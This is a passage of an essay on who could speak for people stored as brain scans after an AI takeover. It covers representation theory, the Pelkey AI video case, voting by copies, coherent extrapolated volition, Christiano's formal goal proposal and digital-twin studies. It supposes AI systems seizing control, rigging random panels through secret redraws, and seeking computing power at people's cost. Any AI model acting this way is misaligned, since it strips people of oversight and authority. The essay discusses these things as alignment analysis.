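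The instructions also should not bind Joan if she wakes up and disagrees with them. Doctors use advance directives when patients can no longer make decisions. A revived Joan can make decisions again, so her present wishes should come first. If there are several copies of her, each should be able to refuse for herself.

The clearest instruction would deal with each of the six acts separately. Joan might allow anyone to scan her brain after her death and keep the scan for 200 years. She might let them run one copy for an hour to ask what she wants, if they agree to accept her first answer. She could forbid editing, any other copying, and passing the file to anyone who rejects these terms. She could also require the holder to erase the file if they can't meet her conditions.

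Even then, the scan might have a small fault that made waking painful, and repairing it would count as editing. No one could ask Joan whether she wanted the repair without first making it or waking her in pain, so someone else would have to decide for her.

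## Who could speak for people who exist only as records?

Joan Pritchard's scan has a small fault that would make waking painful, and her instructions forbid editing. Somebody has to decide whether to repair it. Her brother Alan is her nearest relative, but they haven't spoken since the quarrel over the house. Maureen knows her much better, though she thinks the scan is no more Joan than a photograph. Whoever holds the file understands the fault best but also has the most to gain from a convenient answer.

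### What makes someone a representative

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the standard account of what it means to speak for others in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished several kinds of representation. People may have authorised a representative, for example by election, or may be able to hold the representative to account, usually by voting them out. A representative may also resemble the people they represent, by sharing their background, interests or experiences.

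The person with authority to speak for someone is often not the person who most resembles them. Joan's member of parliament has authority from the voters of Hull and must face them again within a few years, but may never have driven a bus. Another Hull bus driver is much like Joan but has no right to speak for her.

While Joan is a file, she can't appoint anyone to speak for her. She could have named someone before she went into storage, but people whom robots scanned after a takeover, as in *AI 2027*, never had that chance. She also can't dismiss a spokesperson who turns out to be lazy or corrupt. Somebody else could do it for her, but she couldn't dismiss that person either.

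The political theorist Jane Mansbridge offers a partial way around this. She distinguishes between controlling representatives through the threat of punishment and choosing representatives who already want what the voters want. The second approach suits Joan, who can't punish anybody. But Mansbridge thinks the two are always mixed in practice, with some threat of punishment in the background, and stored people can't make threats.

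Mansbridge also points out that accountability can mean giving reasons, as the US Supreme Court does in its opinions. Joan's spokesperson could keep a written explanation of every decision with her file. A spokesperson who expected Joan to wake up and read the explanations might take more care, though writing them would not prevent a bad decision.

Another theorist, Andrew Rehfeld, defines a representative as whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. After a takeover, that audience is the AI, so by this definition Joan's representative is anyone the AI agrees to listen to, even a stranger. The definition helps us work out who would have power, but not whether that person would serve Joan well.

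### The Pelkey video

A family in Arizona has already tried to use AI to let a dead man speak for himself. In 2021, Gabriel Paul Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a veteran of Iraq and Afghanistan, at a red light. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At his sentencing in May 2025, ten people spoke in support of Pelkey, and then the court watched an AI-generated video of Pelkey addressing Horcasitas.

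His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Wales had collected 48 statements from people who knew her brother but struggled to write her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas, but felt sure that her brother would have. Her husband and a business partner made the video in a few days, using her script, a funeral photograph and about four and a half minutes of footage. The speaker in the video first disclosed that he was a version of Pelkey recreated with AI. He then said that he believed in forgiveness, and that in another life he and Horcasitas could probably have been friends.

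The judge, Todd Lang, said "I loved that AI" and that he felt the forgiveness was genuine. He said he hadn't heard Pelkey asking for the maximum sentence, then imposed the maximum of ten and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence. The judges objected to the parts of the video that presented the imaginings of Pelkey's sister as his own thoughts, but not to the real footage of him. They wrote that this "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes a victim would have said and what the victim did say. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, explains that disclosing the use of AI did not solve this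 problem.

The same judge will resentence Horcasitas, though the court had set no firm date by early October. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales said she was prepared to read the same words aloud herself and that Chris's sentiment would not change.

Wales may well have been right about her brother. The state argued that the two were close and that the video was consistent with something Pelkey had written. But he hadn't appointed her and couldn't correct her, and the video's use of his face and voice made this easy to forget. A spokesperson for Joan should therefore say "I think Joan would want the repair" rather than produce a talking likeness of Joan that asks for it. A higher court in Arizona corrected the mistake after 17 months, but there would be no higher court after an AI takeover.

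### Trustees, instructions, advocates and samples

There are at least four ways to arrange for someone to speak for stored people.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the representative? | Who could enforce it after a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | The stored person beforehand, or a court | Nobody, unless the AI still obeys courts |
| Written instructions | Nobody, since the person speaks for herself | The AI that reads them |
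| An AI advocate | Whoever designs it | The advocate, if it is strong enough |
| Waking a sample | Chance, if the draw is honest | The AI that runs the draw |

Trustees already look after property for people who can't act for themselves, such as young children. This works because someone usually notices if a trustee steals, and a court can remove them. A human trustee living under a ruling AI could plead for a stored person, but the AI could ignore the plea or bribe the trustee to drop it. If no humans were alive, the trustees would have to be emulations of human minds, and they would depend on the same computers as the person they represented.

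Even without a takeover, the risk of dishonest trustees grows with the length of storage. Suppose trustees hand over to successors every 20 years, and each handover has a 1 per cent chance of going to someone dishonest who is never removed. After 1,000 years and 50 handovers, the chance that Joan still has honest trustees is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. After 10,000 years it is less than 1 per cent.

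Written instructions carry Joan's own authority and avoid the risk that a representative will die or take bribes. Their weakness is that they can't settle every question about what she meant. Joan forbade editing because she didn't want anyone to change her character, so she might have welcomed a repair. But a holder who wanted to make her more obedient could call that a repair too. Whoever interprets the instructions becomes her real representative, and after a takeover that is the AI. Most people will also have left no instructions.

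An AI advocate could, in principle, enforce its own decisions. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a tentative list of ideas, Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Carl Shulman describe similar "treaty bots", AIs that would be built to enforce an agreement permanently. Such bots could enforce a guarantee of minority rights, but they could equally enforce a tyranny.

Two parties who distrusted each other could build a treaty bot together, but the less capable one might miss a flaw the other had hidden in it. Alternatively, the less capable party could design the bot and the other could inspect it. In a bargain with a superintelligence, humans would have to be the designers, and they might not be able to build one capable enough.

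An advocate strong enough to restrain a ruling AI would be a superintelligence too, and its makers would have to give it the right goals. If they knew how to do that, they could presumably have done it with the ruling AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A weaker advocate could only argue Joan's case, and the ruling AI would have to be willing to listen.

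The remaining option is to ask some of the stored people. Several political theorists favour choosing representatives by lottery. A holder could wake 1,000 people at random, explain the situation and let them decide for the rest. A random sample of that size would usually reflect the whole group's opinions to within about 3 percentage points. The court's objection to the Pelkey video would not apply, because people revived from good scans would be speaking for themselves.

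But waking people changes their interests. Once the 1,000 have friends and plans again, they may not want to share a limited computer with eight billion others. The holder could limit this by drawing a new group after each short term, though the members might not want to go back into storage. Some decisions should not be made by majority vote. A panel could reasonably choose where to keep the files or in what order to wake people, but it should not overrule Maureen's refusal to let anyone scan or run her.

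The draw is also easy to rig. If 30 per cent of stored people favour a plan, about 4 per cent of random panels of 12 will have a majority for it, so an AI that drew panels in secret would probably find one within 25 tries. A random panel of 1,000 would almost never have such a majority. But an AI that could predict people's votes from their scans could fill even a large panel with people who favour the plan, and nobody else could check.

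For a decision about one person, the best representative may be an earlier version of her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind's saved earlier state could review a change's effects and veto it. An unedited Joan could meet an edited Joan and say whether she would be happy to become that version. This would protect her from gradual tampering much better than asking the edited Joan, who may have no complaints. It wouldn't settle whether to make the repair, because the unrepaired Joan would wake in pain.

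### Whose lives are in the records?

A lottery can only draw people whose records are good enough to wake them from. If an AI scanned every brain on Earth, nearly everyone would be eligible. If it had only writings, recordings and medical files, and could somehow rebuild people from them, it would have far better records of some people than of others.

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about 6 billion people used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not. In high-income countries 94 per cent of people were online, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries, so a person in a high-income country was about four times as likely to be leaving any online record. The gap in detailed records is probably wider, since many people online have only a cheap phone and an expensive connection.

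Language makes the imbalance worse. Roughly half of all websites are in English, though fewer than one person in five speaks it. Hindi has more than 600 million speakers but accounts for well under 1 per cent of websites. Joan left forty emails and a choir recording, all in English. A woman of her age in a village without a phone signal might have left a census entry and a few memories among her neighbours, who are also missing from the records.

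A larger sample would not correct for the people without usable records. Suppose three-quarters of humanity have usable records, and 60 per cent of a perfectly random sample of them want the AI to revive everyone. That is 45 per cent of humanity (0.75 × 0.60). The missing quarter might all have agreed or all have refused, so true support could be anywhere between 45 and 70 per cent. Even if the AI woke all six billion recorded people and asked them, it still would not know whether most of humanity wanted everyone revived.

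An AI could give extra weight to the few poor or rural people in its records, as pollsters do. But a villager with a long online history is probably unusual in other ways, and may be a bad guide to what the neighbours wanted. The people left out of the records are at least safer in one way, because nobody can simulate them and trap them in the simulation.

### How many votes does a copied person have?

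Suppose 2,000 revived people vote on whether to let a company manage their computers. Joan and 899 others are in favour and 1,100 are against, so the proposal fails. The company then runs Joan's scan a thousand times instead of once. If every copy has a vote and agrees with the original, the proposal passes by 1,899 to 1,100.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) expect that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they would change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". For example, someone who made copies might have to share a single vote with them. If Joan had copied herself, a thousand Joans would each have a thousandth of a vote, and the proposal would fail again. In their later list, Bostrom and Shulman say more generally that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any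 cause, society must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds.

They suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Being a copy would therefore not make someone matter less, and each Joan's pain would count in full even though she did not have a full vote.

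Sharing a vote seems fair if Joan chose to copy herself. But under that rule, a company that found her troublesome could cut her to a thousandth of a vote by starting 999 copies of her. When the company makes the copies, it would be better to make its owner share a vote with them and let Joan keep hers. If all thousand woke from the same file at the same moment, however, none would be the original, and nobody could say which one should keep Joan's vote.

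Shared votes would also become less fair over time. After twenty years the Joans would have different jobs, friends and opinions, so giving them one vote would be like making twins share a vote. Each copy could instead gain a full vote after some years, as immigrants often do, but a company could make many copies and wait for them to qualify. Any rule that eventually gives copies full votes therefore also needs a limit on copying.

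Living humans might try to avoid the problem by giving emulations no vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether such discrimination against digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They accept that people may owe different things to minds very unlike their own, but point out that this doesn't justify discriminating against emulations, which are very similar to human minds.

Paused emulations raise a different problem, because if eight billion stored people had votes and a trustee cast them, whoever controlled the trustee could outvote everyone who was awake. It seems safer to give stored people rights that others must respect, and votes only when they wake. Bostrom and Shulman make a comparable suggestion about the dead, who might still benefit if others carried out their wishes or built replicas of them. They think it very plausible that past generations should get at least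 some consideration, such as more than 1 per cent of humanity's share of future resources. This would give the dead a claim on the living but no say in how the living governed.

### Keeping living people in control

A trustee is far more useful to Joan if a court can still give orders to whoever holds her file. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. This agreement, the Manchester Compact, would ask for ways for people to intervene, incident reports, and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at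 Center* (2026).

Burnham's principle covers authority as well as survival. A kind AI that kept everyone healthy but made all the decisions would violate it. But according to The Straits Times, the agreement also aims to keep AI working for humanity's benefit, and the same AI might fully meet that aim. If the final text promised benefit without control, it would protect human lives but not human authority.

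Even a promise of human control could be weak. A minister who can switch an AI system off may not understand what it is doing, or may find that hospitals and power stations no longer work without it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, leaders still hold office in 2029 but without real control. Incident reports and independent checks would help officials know when to intervene. The promise also doesn't specify which humans are in control, so even the small committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* would satisfy it.

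Bostrom and Shulman suggest that everybody should have access to at least a "fantastically good life", which someone without any authority could enjoy. They also suggest measures that would give people real power. Present-day humanity would control a significant share of all accessible resources, perhaps 10 per cent, and several groups in society would jointly supervise any AI police or armies, to prevent coups.

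Shulman and Bostrom also consider designing new digital minds that reliably support the rights and privileges of existing humans. They compare this with protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as "the elderly, the disabled, the white rhinos, and the British Royal Family". Some of these groups can influence how they are treated, as elderly people can by voting for better pensions, but white rhinos have no say in conservation policy. Humans who relied entirely on the goodwill of the minds they had designed would be in a position closer to that of the rhinos.

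None of this would help people already in storage much unless somebody could find out how their holders treated them. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. The inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then erase its memory of everything else. Governments could require such inspections of any company that stores brain scans. They could pass the law before anyone has a scan good enough to run, but after a takeover the inspector would have nobody to report to except the AI.

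## Could an AI govern by a record of what humans wanted?

Stored people might not need anyone to speak for them if the AI in charge already wanted what they wanted. For example, an AI could run Hull by working out what Joan Pritchard, stored in a memory bank, would have chosen based on her file. She would have influence without being an agent, as a dead woman does when her will decides who gets her flat. Her record might shape more of the city than her one vote ever did. But she would not have authority, because she couldn't check how the AI read her wishes or change her mind.

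Researchers have proposed several goals of this sort for an AI, mostly with living people in mind. But the AI they describe would work from a description of people rather than from their orders, so in principle it could continue after everyone had gone into storage.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), starts from the difference between what people decide and what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

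To work out Fred's volition, an AI needs information about Fred, which might include "a complete readout of your brain-state". It also needs a procedure for extrapolating from that information. Joan's scan could therefore be an input even if nobody ever ran it.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should extrapolate what humanity as a whole would want under four conditions.

| If we... | What the AI should allow for | How it might apply to Joan |
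|---|---|---|
| knew more | Mistakes about facts | She thinks Alan cheated her over the house, but he didn't |
| thought faster | Ideas that more thought would produce | With another week, she might have found a fair way to split the house |
| were more the people we wished we were | Motives we would rather not have | She dislikes her own spite, so it should count for less |
| had grown up farther together | What people learn from each other | Alan and Maureen might have talked her round |

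The AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. The strength and clarity of a wish count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The extrapolation must also be one that people would want an AI to carry out. If they would prefer another procedure, the AI should switch to it, and if they would prefer none, it should shut itself down.

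Yudkowsky names three ways that extrapolation can be unreliable. "Spread" means that the AI can't predict which of several things a person would want. "Muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone wants a banana only while they haven't got one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should make the AI much more reluctant to do things than to prevent them. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's far wiser future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons no one alive can follow. The AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

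Extrapolation is also meant to correct moral mistakes. Yudkowsky points out how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. An AI that obeyed the recorded wishes of most white passengers in 1950 might have kept that rule for ever. A list of good principles would be no safer, because humans have hundreds of drives and any list would leave most out. An AI that followed such a list might protect people from harm by taking away their freedom.

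Several of the safeguards assume that people are still alive. When humanity's future depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI is supposed to leave the options open and wait. When the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should call a programmer or stop. Yudkowsky promises that "if we scream, the rules change", and says the rules should also change if the AI can predict the screams in advance. If humans exist only as records in a memory bank, nobody can make new decisions, answer the AI's call or object, so the AI has only its predictions to go on.

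Critics have also doubted that the extrapolation would produce a definite answer. Joan might reach one conclusion if she heard Alan's side first and another if she heard Maureen's, and such small differences could build up over years of imagined reflection. Yudkowsky would count this as spread, and the AI would hold back. That rule is sensible when living people can settle the question themselves, but if they are all in storage, it leaves the question unsettled for as long as they stay there.

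### Christiano's mathematical person

Yudkowsky did not specify the extrapolation procedure, which he called "something complicated". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace it with a precise definition. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* expresses the basic idea in one line, in which *w* is a possible world and *U* its value:

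*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The 2012 proposal turns that process into a calculation, which Christiano and his readers discussed in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. The steps are roughly as follows.

1. Researchers record one person's brain in great detail. They define *H* as the mathematical model that accounts for the recordings.
2. They define *T*, an ideal computer with unlimited memory and time. Nobody could build it, but a mathematician can describe it exactly.
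3. The definition places *H* in a simulated environment with access to *T*. There *H* can create a pleasant place to live, add emulations of other people for company and advice, and spend as long as necessary deciding what the AI ought to do.
4. At the end, *H* and any companions produce a single number.
5. The AI in the real world has one goal, which is to make that number as high as possible.

An AI could affect the result of this imaginary calculation because *H* can use *T* to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI, and give a high number only if the AI behaves well in them. So the AI gets a high number by doing what *H* would approve of. *H* might even reward it for replacing itself with a better AI.

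Nobody has to carry out the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the proposal, compares it with defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. No computer could count them, but the definition is exact and mathematicians can estimate *n* very closely. In the same way, an AI might be sure that *H* would disapprove of torture long before it knew *H*'s views on subtler questions.

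If the researchers used Joan's scan for *H*, her judgement would determine the AI's goal even though she never woke up. The AI would govern by its best guess about what she would have concluded if she had thought for centuries.

One of the readers imagined giving the AI a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that identifies the data but can't in practice be turned back into them. The definition would still pick out Joan exactly, and any human could say that Joan would oppose torture, but the AI couldn't work that out from the code. The reader suspected that a young AI with the full scan would be nearly as stuck, because it wouldn't have the computing power to build a usable model from the scan. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models that humans have of one another, or ask them. Asking would be impossible after a takeover that had killed everyone.

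Another reader worried that before an AI understood its goal, it would seek computing power to find out what *H* would say and would have no moral reason to spare anything in its way. Someone replied that an AI clever enough to see that it should take over the world could also see that it should avoid destroying it. If the worry is justified, though, the AI might kill Joan while finding out what she wanted, and carry out her wishes only after her death.

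*H* might also change in the wrong way. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that a person shut in a box to answer a moral question might become mentally ill after the first ten years, or give a wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would be far more comfortable than that. He admitted that people in such a place would realise they were hypothetical, which might change their views about how much hypothetical people matter. They might then tell the AI to look after them instead of the humans outside.

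*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the mathematics conceals moral choices. Somebody must decide whose brain to model, from what moment in their life, in what surroundings and for how long. They must even decide whether the model gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable, but people who had never felt it might care less about those who have. The post favors Yudkowsky's proposal, partly because it consults everyone.

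Christiano described his definition as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he told readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with it.

A later version relies much less on a stored description. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, studied how to make an AI reveal what it knows, for example whether someone has tampered with the cameras that show happy humans. *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a forum discussion, quotes their outline of how such an AI could find a goal. A person judges only what might happen to them over the next 24 hours and chooses somebody to make later judgements, usually their own slightly older self. That self chooses the next, and after many steps the chain reaches people wise enough to judge the far future. The AI still has to predict what these people would choose, but they live ordinary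 lives under its protection. The chain can't start with a stored person unless someone wakes her, because she has no next 24 hours to judge.

### How well do records predict people?

These proposals all need an AI that can predict people from information about them. Nobody can test this with human brain scans yet, but researchers have tried it with interviews and questionnaires.

In November 2024, Park, Zou, Shaw and colleagues published *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

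On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the simulations gave the same answer as the real person about 69 per cent of the time. The participants matched their own earlier answers only about 81 per cent of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives the study's headline result:

0.69 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.85.

The simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political leanings scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so a two-hour interview added 14 points. The simulations were worse at predicting people's behaviour in economic games.

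Larger tests followed in 2025. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui, Peng and colleagues asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four sessions. They used the answers to build "digital twins", language models instructed to respond as particular people. The twins were about 72 per cent accurate in predicting answers that the researchers had held back, compared with about 82 per cent for people who answered the same questions again. These results were close to what Park and colleagues had found.

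The twins did worse on new material. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Peng, Gui, Merlau and colleagues ran 19 new studies on members of the same panel and their twins, and compared 164 outcomes. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but simulations given only demographic facts were just as accurate. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's.

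High accuracy and low correlation can go together because most people give similar answers. If nearly everyone in Hull rates the bus service 4 or 5 out of 7, a twin that always answers 5 will be close for almost all of them, but it can't distinguish one resident from another. A correlation of 0.2 means that a twin's answers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04). The detailed personal information did raise the correlation. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, which would give those people a further advantage in any government by record.

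A superintelligence with good brain scans should do far better than a language model with a questionnaire, but people would still change. Participants in the 2024 study answered about one question in five differently after two weeks, so even a perfect record describes someone as they were on a particular day.

The predictions that matter most would also be much harder to check. Researchers could score the twins' answers because the real people had answered the same questions, but nobody knows what Joan would want after a hundred years of reflection.

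The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is more hopeful about predicting values from a limited sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), he observes that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to infer the rest. He argues that this is possible because values have a rational structure, which lets an AI infer some of them from others. For example, if Joan values the choir for the company as well as the singing, an AI could guess that she would dislike a plan to give every singer a flawless private accompanist, even if it had never seen her refuse one. Such inferences would help an AI fill gaps in a record, but they could also spread a mistake. If the AI wrongly concluded that Joan went only for the music, it would also wrongly predict that she would welcome the accompanist.

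### What strong optimisation does to mistakes

An AI that chooses among very many plans will tend to choose one that its records overrate. Suppose it has 1,000 plans for running Hull. Each has a true value *V*, which measures how good it would really be for the people in the records, and a score *S*, which is the AI's estimate. The two differ by an error *E*:

*S* = *V* + *E*.

*V* and *E* are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI adopts the plan with the highest score.

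The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best available plan has a true value of about that much. Scores also include errors, which raise their standard deviation to √2, or about 1.41, so the winning score is about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any score is true value. The winning plan therefore has a true value of about 2.3.

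The AI has done quite well, since a plan chosen at random would be worth 0 on average. But it missed a better plan and estimated the value of the one it chose at twice the true figure. That plan ranked first partly because it was good and partly because the AI happened to overestimate it.

If the AI searches a million plans, the plan it scores highest has a score of about 6.9 but a true value of about 3.4, while the best plan available has a true value of about 4.9. Searching more plans still leads to a better choice, but the AI overestimates that choice by more.

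The result is very different if large errors are common. Suppose the typical error is ten times as large for one plan in a hundred, perhaps because the plan involves something nobody in the records had thought about. About ten of 1,000 plans will be of this kind, and one of them will nearly always rank first.

| Plans and errors | Winning score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
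| 1,000 plans, ordinary errors | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 plans, ordinary errors | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 plans, one in 100 with a tenfold error | About 15 | About 0.2 | 3.2 |

In the last row, the AI has chosen a plan that it rates highly but that is hardly better than a random one. An AI that accounted for how often large errors occur would discount a score of 15. Its best choice would be a plan that scored a little over 4, which would have a true value of about 1.9.

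According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, optimising even a reasonable approximation of the right goal would lead to extremely different results from optimising the goal itself. The post cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming at it. The law supports this claim only when some errors in the approximation are very large. A superintelligence would probably face such errors, because it could think of plans far stranger than anything people had expressed a view on. It would also design its plans instead of drawing them at random, so it might unintentionally produce plans that exploit faults in its records.

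### Could a model of Joan object?

Unlike a record, living people can notice when a plan is bad. Suppose the people of Hull could try the ten highest-scoring plans and keep the one they liked best. With ordinary errors, they would end up with a plan worth about 3.0, compared with 2.3 if the AI imposed the highest-scoring one. With occasional large errors, they would get about 2.9 instead of 0.2. This assumes they can recognise a good plan when they live under it and can undo a bad one. If so, their ability to object would improve the result far more than modestly better records would.

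A supporter of government by record can reply that a good enough model of Joan would also learn and object. In Christiano's proposal, *H* can study for centuries and give up any opinion it finds to be mistaken. Yudkowsky's AI treats a predicted scream as a reason to change the rules. If the model reacts to each of the ten plans exactly as Joan would, the AI can test them on the model, and nobody has to live under the bad ones.

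The reply holds for a perfect model, but an imperfect one may share the mistakes it is supposed to catch. Suppose the AI's preferred plan is to replace every bus in Hull with silent private cars. The real Joan would soon be miserable without passengers to chat to, but her file doesn't show how much she depends on them. The AI therefore overrates the plan, and the modelled Joan doesn't object because she is built from the same file.

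A model detailed enough to avoid this might be conscious. Running it would then be a revival, and would need Joan's permission. The AI could instead reason about the model without running it, as Christiano suggests, but then her objections would exist only as the AI's beliefs about them, and nobody could complain if those beliefs were wrong.

An AI that sincerely governed by these records might not leave people in storage for long. Most people want to live and to have some say in their own lives, and their records would show this. If revival were possible, the AI would have a strong reason to wake everyone who would have wanted it and let them make their own decisions. An AI would need a very good justification for keeping all eight billion people in storage while claiming to follow their wishes.

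### Humans who serve ants

Recorded people would have no views about many of a superintelligence's options. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks this would be a problem even for an AI that wanted to obey. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants had somehow made humans serve the ants' interests, as the ants understand them. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans living in different versions of this world.

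In the simplest version, the humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, and when the ants start dying, they carry on with their work. In the next version, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters and are free to act as they like, so they cover the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them. Ants could not have foreseen this or understood it afterwards.

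Stricter rules prevent the farms but make the humans less useful. In one memoir, the humans study science in their spare time but still only build bridges and kill predators. In another, they may inform the ants but not act, and they can't explain a fungus to an ant. Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal. In each case, many ants die of a disease that the humans could have fought.

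In the sixth memoir, the humans may change anything except the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars and other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth. The ants are safe, but they can never go to another planet, even if they might have liked to, because that would alter the hill.

The last memoir comes closest to government by record. The humans have given up talking to the ants about difficult matters. Instead, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences uses observations and a little simple communication to work out what the ants would want. After some controversy, it has decided that the ants would probably like to travel at nearly the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The narrator is one of the engineers who make this possible.

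Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer. An ant that could understand relativity would be so different from real ants that its opinion might not show what ants want. If the Council gave up on the question and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants instead of theirs. An AI with a complete archive of humanity could have the same problem. Its records might show exactly what Joan thought about buses, her brother and Handel without any of those opinions being relevant to the decision it had to make.

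Humans may not be that much like ants. If they could eventually learn everything a superintelligence understands, given enough help, they could still usefully advise it. Conitzer considers this possibility but isn't persuaded, noting that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century. He also sets aside brain emulation and other ways of enhancing human minds, whereas *H* in Christiano's proposal can grow far beyond an ordinary human. But the further *H* grows, the more its opinions resemble those of the ant who understands relativity.

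If there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might discover them without consulting anyone's records. Conitzer thinks this would make it more reasonable to trust an AI's judgement, but warns that the right thing to do might not suit humans. In his example, the right thing might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

Unlike people, the ants also can't express general wishes about things they don't understand. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he would certainly not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Joan's record would rule out many futures in the same way, including most of those with anteater farms. But it would be a much poorer guide to which of the remaining futures she would like best, so the AI would have to choose for her.
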